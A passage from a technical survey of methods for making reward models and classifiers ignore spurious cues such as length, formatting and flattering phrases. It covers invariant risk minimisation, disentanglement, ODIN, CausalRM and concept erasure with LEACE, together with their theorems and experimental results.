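To test flattery, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some of the training responses. In one setting, 40% of the data contained the phrase, and it was in the preferred response 70% of the time. They then tested each reward model on clean pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy on both. The ordinary reward model scored 84.4% on the clean pairs and 82.6% with the phrase, while DIR scored 87.4% and 88.6%.

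When the phrase was instead on the rejected side 70% of the time during training, DIR scored 87.4% on clean pairs and 93.9% when the phrase was added to the rejected responses. The ordinary reward model scored 86.0% and 88.9%. Li and colleagues count DIR's higher accuracy as a success, but the larger gap between its two scores suggests that it penalised the phrase more heavily than the ordinary model did. Because the test adds the phrase only to rejected responses, a model can score well by either ignoring the phrase or penalising it.

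The formatting test is more informative because the ideal win rate is 50%. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold type and lists. With ordinary training, the formatted version won 89.0% of the time for bold and 92.5% for lists. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the formatted examples had also brought the rates close to 50%, but it had lowered accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions. DIR raised that accuracy from 71.4% to 80.1%, but lowered accuracy on the easier chat questions from 98.3% to 93.0%.

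Training can include a separate penalty for each cue. With penalties for both length and flattery, the reward model did better on both cues than with ordinary training, but the improvement on each was smaller than with a penalty for that cue alone. Each added cue needs its own labels and classifier.

### One rule for every environment

The methods so far need someone to name the cue. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that needs only data from several environments, such as photographs from different places or patients from different hospitals. The idea is that the link between content and label should be the same in every environment, while the link between a spurious cue and the label will vary. Training should therefore look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

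Searching for such a representation directly is hard, so they use a penalty. Let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi(x)$ the network's output. Multiply the output by a number $w$, which is fixed at 1, and ask whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in that environment:

$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero if no environment would benefit from making the predictions more or less confident.

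The main experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape could be right only 75% of the time. Each image was red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it was a better predictor than shape during training. In the test environment, colour matched the label in only 10% of the images.

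Two simple rules, one based on shape and the other on colour, show how the penalty works. The shape rule should assign a probability of 75% to the label it favours in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The colour rule should assign 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Its best compromise is about 85%, which is slightly too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second, but the squared gradient is only about 0.0075 in each. Since the colour rule also has a lower ordinary loss, $\lambda$ has to be about 20 before the shape rule has the lower total loss.

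| Accuracy on coloured digits | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The model trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour and failed when the colours were reversed. Invariant risk minimisation came much closer to the best rule based on shape, even though nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore. Removing the colour by hand worked better still, so the method is most useful when nobody knows what to remove.

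In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when the method fails. In their model, the label determines both content features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and $d$ surface features, whose relation to it varies. For linear predictors, they proved that with $d$ or fewer environments, there can be a predictor that uses surface features, satisfies the invariance condition exactly, and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on content. Each environment rules out only some combinations of surface features, so there have to be more environments than surface features. Two environments can be enough for a single cue such as colour, but real photographs and texts have many such cues.

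The result is worse for non-linear predictors. A network can satisfy the condition almost perfectly on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on test environments that differ enough from them, because the penalty constrains the network only where there are training data.

These methods have also shown little benefit in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares methods on seven image collections using the same networks and the same tuning effort. Each test holds out one environment and trains on the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for invariant risk minimisation and 66.1% for domain-adversarial training. None of the 14 methods beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point.

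Results on DomainBed's version of the coloured digits suggest that invariant risk minimisation can fail because its settings are hard to choose. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings such as the penalty weight $\lambda$ using held-out data from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. When they used data from the test environment instead, the scores were 67.7% and 57.8%. The penalty can help, but a network that uses colour scores better in the training environments than one that doesn't, so choosing settings with data from those environments favours the wrong ones. Developers who don't know how the cue will change have no obvious way to choose the right settings.

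Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks do not change spurious correlations enough to test whether removing spurious features helps. On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. If the correlations reversed, a model that relied on them would do better on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. Ordinary training may therefore outperform methods designed to remove spurious features on DomainBed partly because those features still predict the right answer in the test data. This means the DomainBed results don't show that removing spurious features is pointless, though it remains to be shown that any particular method can do it.

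### Which kind of independence to demand

Most of these penalties are meant to make a representation or a score independent of a cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that "independent" can mean two things, and that the right one depends on how the data were generated.

They start from what developers actually want. Let $x(z)$ be the input as it would have been if the cue had taken the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

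$$f(x(z)) = f(x(z')) \quad\text{for all values } z, z'.$$

This is the earlier rewriting test, applied to every input. Real datasets seldom contain both versions of an input, so Veitch and colleagues asked what pattern the predictions of a model that passes the test would show in ordinary data.

If the label comes after the text, as when a reader decides whether a review is helpful, and the cue and the label are linked by a common cause, an invariant predictor's score should be independent of the cue, $f(x)\perp z$. If the label comes before the text, as when a customer decides on a rating before writing the review, the score should be independent of the cue among inputs with the same label, $f(x)\perp z\mid y$.

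Using the wrong condition can lower accuracy. Suppose half of all reviews are long, and 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are positive. A perfect predictor will call 80% of the long reviews and 20% of the short ones positive, so its output is correlated with length even if it never uses length. Requiring $f(x)\perp z$ would force it to call the same share of both groups positive, which would limit its accuracy to 70%. The perfect predictor does satisfy the second condition, because it treats long and short reviews with the same rating alike.

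The order of text and label does not always determine which condition applies. If the label comes after the text but its link with the cue arises from how the examples were selected, the second condition can be the right one. Both conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to ignore the cue, because it can satisfy them on average and still change its answer when someone edits the cue in a particular input.

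In preference data, annotators read the responses before they choose, so the label comes after the text. DIR nevertheless comes closer to the second condition. It always subtracts the rejected response from the preferred one, so every pair has the same label, and its penalty compares pairs where the longer response was preferred with pairs where the shorter one was. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies counterfactual invariance to reward models by making distributions of representations match. Li and colleagues object that this can give similar scores to groups of responses that differ in quality.

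The same objection can apply to either condition. Veitch and colleagues' results assume that the part of the text unaffected by the cue has no separate link to the cue. Preference data can easily violate this, for example if the people or models that write longer answers also get more of the steps right. A score based only on correctness would then be higher on average for longer answers, even among responses with the same label. Penalizing any dependence on length would therefore push the reward model away from correctness.

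## Can content and style be put in separate parts of a representation?

The penalties described so far are meant to remove information about a cue. Disentanglement keeps the information but puts separate factors in separate parts of the representation. In a disentangled representation of coloured digits, one coordinate might encode the shape and another the colour, and recolouring a digit would change only the colour coordinate. A developer could train a classifier on the shape alone and keep the colour for a task that needs it. It is difficult to get a network to separate the factors correctly, because unlabelled data do not determine how they should be separated.

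### Sorting factors without labels

Most attempts to disentangle factors without labels use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over a short vector $z$, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Its decoder tries to reconstruct the image from a random sample of $z$. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

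$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term falls as the reconstruction improves. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. An ordinary variational autoencoder has $\beta = 1$, and a larger value makes it more costly to store information in $z$. Averaged over all images, the second term splits into

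$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of $z$ over the whole dataset. The penalty therefore discourages dependence between coordinates as well as the storage of information. The hope is that the network will respond by giving each independent factor its own coordinate.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the images alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose a program draws a shape value $z_1$ and a colour value $z_2$ independently from standard normal distributions and renders an image from them. Now define

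$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal, so another program could draw them, convert them back into a shape and a colour, and render exactly the same distribution of images. But if the shape stays at 1 and the colour changes from 1 to −1, the pair $(u_1, u_2)$ goes from (1.41, 0) to (0, 1.41), so both coordinates change. A method that receives only images cannot determine which program made them, and a representation that separates the factors of one program mixes those of the other.

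The same method works for other distributions if one first converts each factor into a normal variable, then rotates the variables as above and converts them back. For any two or more independent factors, the theorem gives infinitely many mixtures that fit the data equally well.

Disentanglement is still possible in practice despite the theorem, because real images have structure and a particular network may happen to favour the right solution. But such a preference is an assumption about the data, and it has to be correct. Independence is an especially awkward assumption for spurious features. If most of the cows in a dataset stand on grass, a representation with one coordinate for the animal and another for the background will have correlated coordinates, which the penalty discourages.

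Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models using six methods, including the β-VAE, with six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven datasets of simple images whose true factors were known. How well a model separated these factors depended less on the method than on the penalty strength and the random starting point. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without using the true factors, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

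The penalties made the sampled coordinates largely uncorrelated. But developers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. Better-disentangled representations also did not seem to reduce the number of labelled examples that a later classifier needed. Needing fewer labels is a different benefit from robustness to a cue, so this result does not rule out disentanglement as a remedy for spurious features. However, a developer who wants content in a known place has to supply further information.

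### Letting augmentation define style

One source of such information is data augmentation, the practice of altering training images in ways that should not affect their content, for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring them. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image and trains an encoder to give the copies similar representations. If $u_i$ and $u_i'$ are the representations of the two copies of image $i$ in a batch of $K$ images, the usual loss is

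$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j')/\tau\big)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The numerator rewards agreement between copies of the same image. The denominator penalises similarity to other images, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same representation.

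von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved that this kind of training can separate content from style. They assume that a smooth, invertible function $f$ produces each image from content variables $c$ and style variables $s$. An altered copy has the same content and partly different style:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s}).$$

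The augmentation must leave the content $c$ completely unchanged. It doesn't have to change every style variable each time; flipping a picture, for example, does not change its colours. Unlike the factors in the impossibility theorem, content and style may depend on each other, and content may even cause style, as when a cow's presence makes grass more likely.

A linear example shows why the method works. Suppose content $c$ and style $s$ are single numbers and the representation is $ac + bs$. The representations of two copies of an image with styles $s$ and $\tilde{s}$ differ by $b(s-\tilde{s})$, so they always agree only if $b$ is zero. Setting $a$ to zero too would give every image the same representation, which the denominator penalises, so $a$ stays nonzero and the encoder represents only the content.

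The theorem extends this to complicated images and flexible networks. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the learned representation is an invertible function of $c$, so it contains all of the content and nothing else. Individual content factors may still be mixed together within it, as the impossibility theorem suggests. A probe might also predict the background from a representation that contains only content. For example, if cows usually stand on grass, the probe can guess that the background is grass when the animal is a cow.

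Content here means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. Flipping and recolouring a photograph of a cow on grass changes neither the cow nor the grass behind it, so the background counts as content and training encourages the encoder to keep it. To make the background count as style, a developer would have to paste the cow onto other backgrounds. It is just as easy to remove information that a task needs, as when recolouring removes the colour a classifier needs to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the augmentations is arguably a weak form of supervision, and this choice supplies the information that the impossibility theorem requires.

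### One head for quality and one for length

Augmentation is harder for text, but developers of reward models can instead label the surface feature. Length is the easiest to label because a program can count tokens. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used these counts to split a reward model's score into one part for quality and another for length.

An ordinary reward model computes a representation $h$ of the prompt and response and applies one linear layer, the head, to turn it into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same representation, $r^Q = W_Q h$ for quality and $r^L = W_L h$ for length. The ranking loss uses their sum:

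$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 66% of the time. To predict this, a model with a single head has to score the longer answer $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$ points higher. With two heads, the length head can supply the 0.66 points and the quality head can score the answers equally. If the developer then removes the length head, no preference for length remains.

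The ranking loss does not ensure that the heads divide the work this way. Adding any multiple of the length to $r^Q$ and subtracting it from $r^L$ leaves the sum unchanged, so the loss cannot distinguish a clean split from a mixed one. This is the problem of the impossibility theorem again, and Chen and colleagues cite that theorem as their reason for using length labels. Their next term is

$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

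where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head does not correlate with it at all. An orthogonality term, $\mathcal{L}^O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads to read different directions of the representation. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^L(y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O.$$

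A quality head with all-zero weights would trivially satisfy the added terms, so the method fixes the size of both heads' weights. During reinforcement learning, only $r^Q$ scores the policy's responses.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, on 22,065 comparisons between human-written responses. A rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN. The two models differed much less in which responses they chose.

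| Accuracy on test pairs | Preferred response longer | Rejected response longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality term | 83.3% | 44.8% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |

The gap between the two kinds of pair shrank only from 47.5 to 37 points. Some gap could remain even in a reward model that ignores length, since longer answers may contain more of what people want. But the correlation term mostly compares responses to different prompts, so the quality head can also satisfy it by lowering all its scores on prompts that call for long answers, without ranking any pair differently. (Zero correlation is also the wrong target if longer answers really are better.)

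The more important test was whether policies trained with ODIN improve without becoming wordier. Chen and colleagues compared ODIN with a simpler method, which keeps the ordinary reward model and subtracts a length penalty $\alpha L(y)$ from its score during reinforcement learning. They trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna's, and plotted the results against average length. They then compared the methods by their best results at each length, so that a policy could not win merely by writing more.

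The length penalty improved on the ordinary reward model, and ODIN improved on the penalty, with both reinforcement-learning algorithms tested. ODIN stayed ahead at average lengths of 210 tokens and above, although the competing methods had a larger tuning budget overall. The direct comparison with the length penalty used fewer runs. Eight students also compared answers of similar length from policies trained with ODIN and policies trained with the penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested, by a larger margin when the answers were longer.

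Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty does worse because it can remove only a linear effect of length. The results also fit the explanation that ODIN's advantage comes partly from training the quality head alongside a length head, which makes the quality head less likely to learn length.

### Splitting the representation without naming a cue

ODIN needs a measurement of every cue it removes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed CausalRM, which trains on ordinary preference pairs and needs no cue labels. It encodes the reward model's representation $h$ in two vectors, $z^c$ for what should determine the reward and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. Like a β-VAE, it encodes them as normal distributions and penalises their divergence from a standard normal. A linear head computes the reward from $z^c$ alone,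 and a decoder is trained to reconstruct $h$ from both vectors.

An adversary tries to predict which response people preferred from $z^{nc}$, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this. The full objective is

$$\min\,\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}^{c} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}^{nc} - \lambda_4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

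Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, the two KL terms limit the information in each vector, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss.

This objective seems unable to distinguish spurious cues from useful ones. If longer answers are usually preferred in the training data, length predicts the preference, so the adversary penalises the encoder for storing length in $z^{nc}$. That pushes length towards $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The limit on the information in $z^c$ works against this, but it restricts only the amount of information, whether useful or spurious.

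Yang and colleagues prove that the reward-relevant variables are recoverable up to an invertible function. The proof assumes data from several environments in which the spurious variables behave differently, and a learned $z^c$ whose distribution is the same in all of them. Their training objective does not use separate environments or enforce that condition, so the theorem does not guarantee this recovery in the model they trained.

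CausalRM nevertheless did well in their experiments. In one, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" as a spurious cue to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. At test time, preferred and rejected responses each had a 30% chance of containing it. The ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a drop of only 1.7 points, while a version of ODIN adapted to this phrase scored 66.7%.

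Removing the adversary lowered accuracy to 67.3%, and removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. The limits therefore seem to matter more than the adversary. However, removing them also lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on mathematics pairs with no planted phrase, so part of the drop was a general loss of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average score on mathematical solutions hardly varies with their length. When they grouped solutions by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN. This statistic compares solutions to different problems, so it has the same weakness as any correlation pooled over prompts.

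Contrast pairs provide better evidence that the method preserves content. Yang and colleagues changed the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one and left the working as it was. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. They also trained policies on mathematics and tested them on five other collections of problems. The policy trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% correctly, while the policies trained with the ordinary reward model and the best competing method answered 83.1% and 88.5% correctly.

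### Finding the content before learning the preferences

In CausalRM, the preference labels help decide what goes into each part of the representation, so a cue that predicts the labels can influence the split. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) avoid this by learning the split without preference labels, then training a reward model on the content part.

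The split does need a surrogate $S$, a label for the spurious attribute, such as whether a response contains a certain phrase. They assume that latent variables $Z$ generate each text and divide these into $Z_S$, which depend on $S$, and $Z_C$, the largest set that does not. A variational autoencoder learns both parts by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T\mid Z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(Z\mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_C, S).$$

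The first term is the error in reconstructing the text $T$. The second differs from the β-VAE's penalty because the target distribution for the spurious part can change with $S$. The third uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures statistical dependence and can detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones.

Ng and colleagues prove that a model that matches the data distribution recovers $Z_C$ up to an invertible function. The main condition is that $S$ must affect the spurious variables enough that the probability of any event that depends on $Z_S$ differs between at least two values of $S$. Unlike CausalRM's theorem, this one describes the quantities that the method uses, although real training has limited data and may not find the best solution.

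The definition of $Z_C$ has the same drawback as penalizing any dependence on the cue. If longer answers contain more correct steps, a split that uses length as the surrogate would put correctness among the spurious variables.

Another theorem uses several annotators instead of a surrogate. If one annotator's judgements depend on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. The shared variables can be recovered under certain conditions, including that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the variables. They are the content only if every annotator uses all of the content and no spurious variable influences everyone. If every annotator liked long answers, for example, length would be among the shared variables. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate.

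On artificial data, the true and learned content variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For text, the encoder was BERT and the decoder was GPT-2, both small by current standards. One experiment planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preference data. Another used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size, and the reward model had to prefer the correct verdict on each review. The tests varied how often the cue pointed to the right answer and recorded the lowest accuracy.

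| Lowest accuracy | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model on BERT | 47% | 31% |
| With a penalty for invariance | 54% | 34% |
| Reward model on $Z_C$ | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The improvement is large, but 60% is still poor when guessing gives about 50%. On the shoe reviews, the ordinary model scored 31% and a reward model that used both parts of the representation scored 55%, so most of the gain seems to come from passing the text through the autoencoder rather than from the split. Discarding $Z_S$ added the last five points and had a clearer effect on a separate measure of reliance on the colour and size concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

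### Using the prompt to identify the content

A response's content should relate to its prompt, whereas a flattering opening could go with almost any prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use this difference to find the relevant part of a response without labelling any cues. They train a decoder to infer the prompt from the response, and make the reward model favour responses whose prompts are easy to infer.

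They first pass the response through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a language model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Let $u$ be this list for a response and $x$ a vector that represents the prompt. A linear decoder predicts $x$ from $u$, and its squared error is the alignment score:

$$s(u,x) = \|\hat{L}u + \hat{b} - x\|^2.$$

A low score means the response reveals a lot about the prompt. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The models' habits should vary between responses to the same prompt, so the decoder should learn to ignore those habits.

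The reward model then trains on the difference in its own scores plus a multiple of the difference in alignment scores:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) + k\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

If the preferred response's alignment score is lower by $1/k$, the added term is −1, and the reward model has to score the two responses one point further apart to reach the same loss. Lu and colleagues show that the fitted reward is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the alignment score, so it penalises responses that reveal little about the prompt.

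The paper also proves that the decoder's output is, with high probability, close to what it would be without the spurious features. The proof assumes that intent and spurious features contribute separately and additively to the response's representation, and that the spurious features are independent of the prompt. Length and lists violate the independence assumption, because requests for essays get long answers and requests for recipes get lists. A list therefore helps predict the prompt, so the decoder may learn to use it. The bound on the error also includes a term that grows with the strength of the spurious features and does not shrink with more data.

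In tests, the decoder assigned a lower error to the original response than to a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases. The figure was 79.3% with one response per prompt, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so seeing several responses to the same prompt helps. The decoder did no better than chance at telling responses people had preferred from those they had rejected. It measures whether a response is about the prompt, not whether it is correct. The false answer about Schrödinger's cat in RM-Bench, for instance, would probably reveal its prompt as well as the true one does.

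With a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.9%, while accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues expected trouble with safety because a good refusal does not do what the prompt asks. They had already switched off the added term for the roughly 7% of pairs in which the preferred response had a much higher alignment error. With the 2-billion-parameter version, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but a competing method that adds counterexamples to the data reached 75.5%.

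Lu and colleagues also compared long and short rewrites of the same helpful answers. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model chose the long version only 24.6% of the time, so it was biased towards short answers. Adding the alignment term raised this to 48.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. When both versions were long but one drifted off topic, the model with the alignment term chose the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

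The alignment term had a small effect on the chosen answers. When the reward models picked the best of eight candidate answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the term raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and cut the average answer length from 1,667 to 1,611 characters. The ordinary win rate stayed at 41.0%.

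## Can a surface feature be removed from a trained model?

Training a new reward model for every cue is expensive, and many developers use reward models that somebody else trained. Developers can instead edit the representations that the model computes for each input, without changing its weights. These edits are easy to apply and undo, but the developer has to find where the representation encodes the cue.

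### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit assumes that the cue has its own direction, so that adding more of the cue to an input always moves the representation the same way. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The product $v^\top h$ measures how much of the cue the representation $h$ contains, and projection subtracts that amount:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v^\top h)\,v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the feature is removed. In a made-up example, $h = (2, 3)$ has one coordinate for correctness and one for verbosity, and the direction for verbosity is $v = (0, 1)$. Full projection, with $\alpha = 1$, gives $(2, 0)$, and half strength, with $\alpha = 0.5$, gives $(2, 1.5)$.

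Suppose a reward head with weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ turns this representation into a score. A correct, terse answer at $(2, 1)$ scores 2.5, and a wrong, wordy one at $(1, 5)$ scores 3.5. After full projection the scores are 2 and 1, so the correct answer scores higher. At half strength, both answers score 2.25.

Applying the edit just before a linear head like this one is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - \alpha(w^\top v)v$. If $w^\top v$ is zero, the head's scores already don't depend on the direction $v$, so the edit doesn't change them, however clearly the representation encodes the cue.

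A common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average representation of examples without the cue from the average of examples with it, and scale the result to length 1. If the contrast pairs differ only in the cue, everything else cancels. But if the wordy examples are also more often correct, $v$ will point partly towards correctness. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ in the example, full projection changes the head's effective weights from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.4, -0.3)$. The reward model would then give correctness too little weight and penalise verbosity.

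### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from the representations, then projects out the direction of the classifier's weights. It trains another classifier on what is left and repeats these steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Removing a feature by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting out its direction can take several rounds, even in a simple case. Suppose there are equal numbers of wordy and terse responses, whose representations average $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ respectively. Within each group, the two coordinates vary independently and normally, with variances 1 and 4. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second because it is less noisy. Projecting out the direction $(4,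 1)$ leaves the group averages 1.46 apart, so a new classifier can still distinguish the groups better than chance. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which leaves no information in the representation.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for success and a formula for the smallest edit that meets it. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the group an example belongs to, such as wordy or terse. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor $b + WX$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The theorem is that this holds exactly when all the groups have the same mean:

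$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all the group means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each, so its total loss is at least that of a constant guess.

The other half uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The best constant guess gives each group a probability equal to its frequency $p_i$. At that guess, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for group $i$ is $p_i(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i])$. If any group's mean differs from the overall mean, its slope is not zero, so a small change in the weights gives a linear predictor that has a lower loss than the constant guess.

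Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ is no longer a classifier's weights but a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that covary with $Z$, and the pseudo-inverse $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two groups whose means differ by $\delta$, an overall mean $\mu$, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

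$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

LEACE moves each point along the difference in means, $\delta$, as ordinary projection does, but the distance depends more on the less noisy coordinates. In the example, it subtracts $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$ from both coordinates. After one step, both group means are $(0, 0)$, and the difference between the two coordinates has not changed. Ordinary projection also makes the means equal, but its mean squared change is 4.5, compared with 3.6 for LEACE.

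A nonlinear classifier may still recover the cue. For example, a coordinate might be 0 for every terse response, −1 for half the wordy ones and 1 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged, but a classifier that squares it can identify every wordy response. The theorem doesn't limit how much a nonlinear classifier can recover, so this has to be measured separately for each representation.

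A linear reward head cannot use any nonlinear information about the feature that remains after the edit, so its average score is the same for both groups. The later layers of a network can compute nonlinear functions, so an edit in the middle of the network gives less assurance. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the formula at every layer in turn, and cites evidence that networks encode many features in linear subspaces. That evidence makes nonlinear recovery less of a concern but does not rule it out. The guarantee also holds only for data with the same group means as the sample used to compute the edit.

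Erasing a cue can damage content encoded in the same directions. Pont and Garth (2026) measure this damage in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. Let $m$ be the amount by which a probe for the content beats a constant guess, and $m'$ the same amount after LEACE erases the cue. The interference is $1 - m'/m$, so it is 0.75 if the probe's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

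Their method first trains a transformation of the representation that reduces such overlaps, then applies an existing erasure method. They report that this raised worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst, by an average of 21.89 points. The erased concepts were about as recoverable as with erasure alone.

### Length in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied projection to reward models and called the method mechanistic reward shaping. They used the difference in means as the direction and removed it from the last layer's representation of the final token, just before the reward head. To remove several directions at once, they first made them perpendicular to one another.

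The tests covered an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones. Three of the newer models come from Skywork and share a training procedure but start from different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

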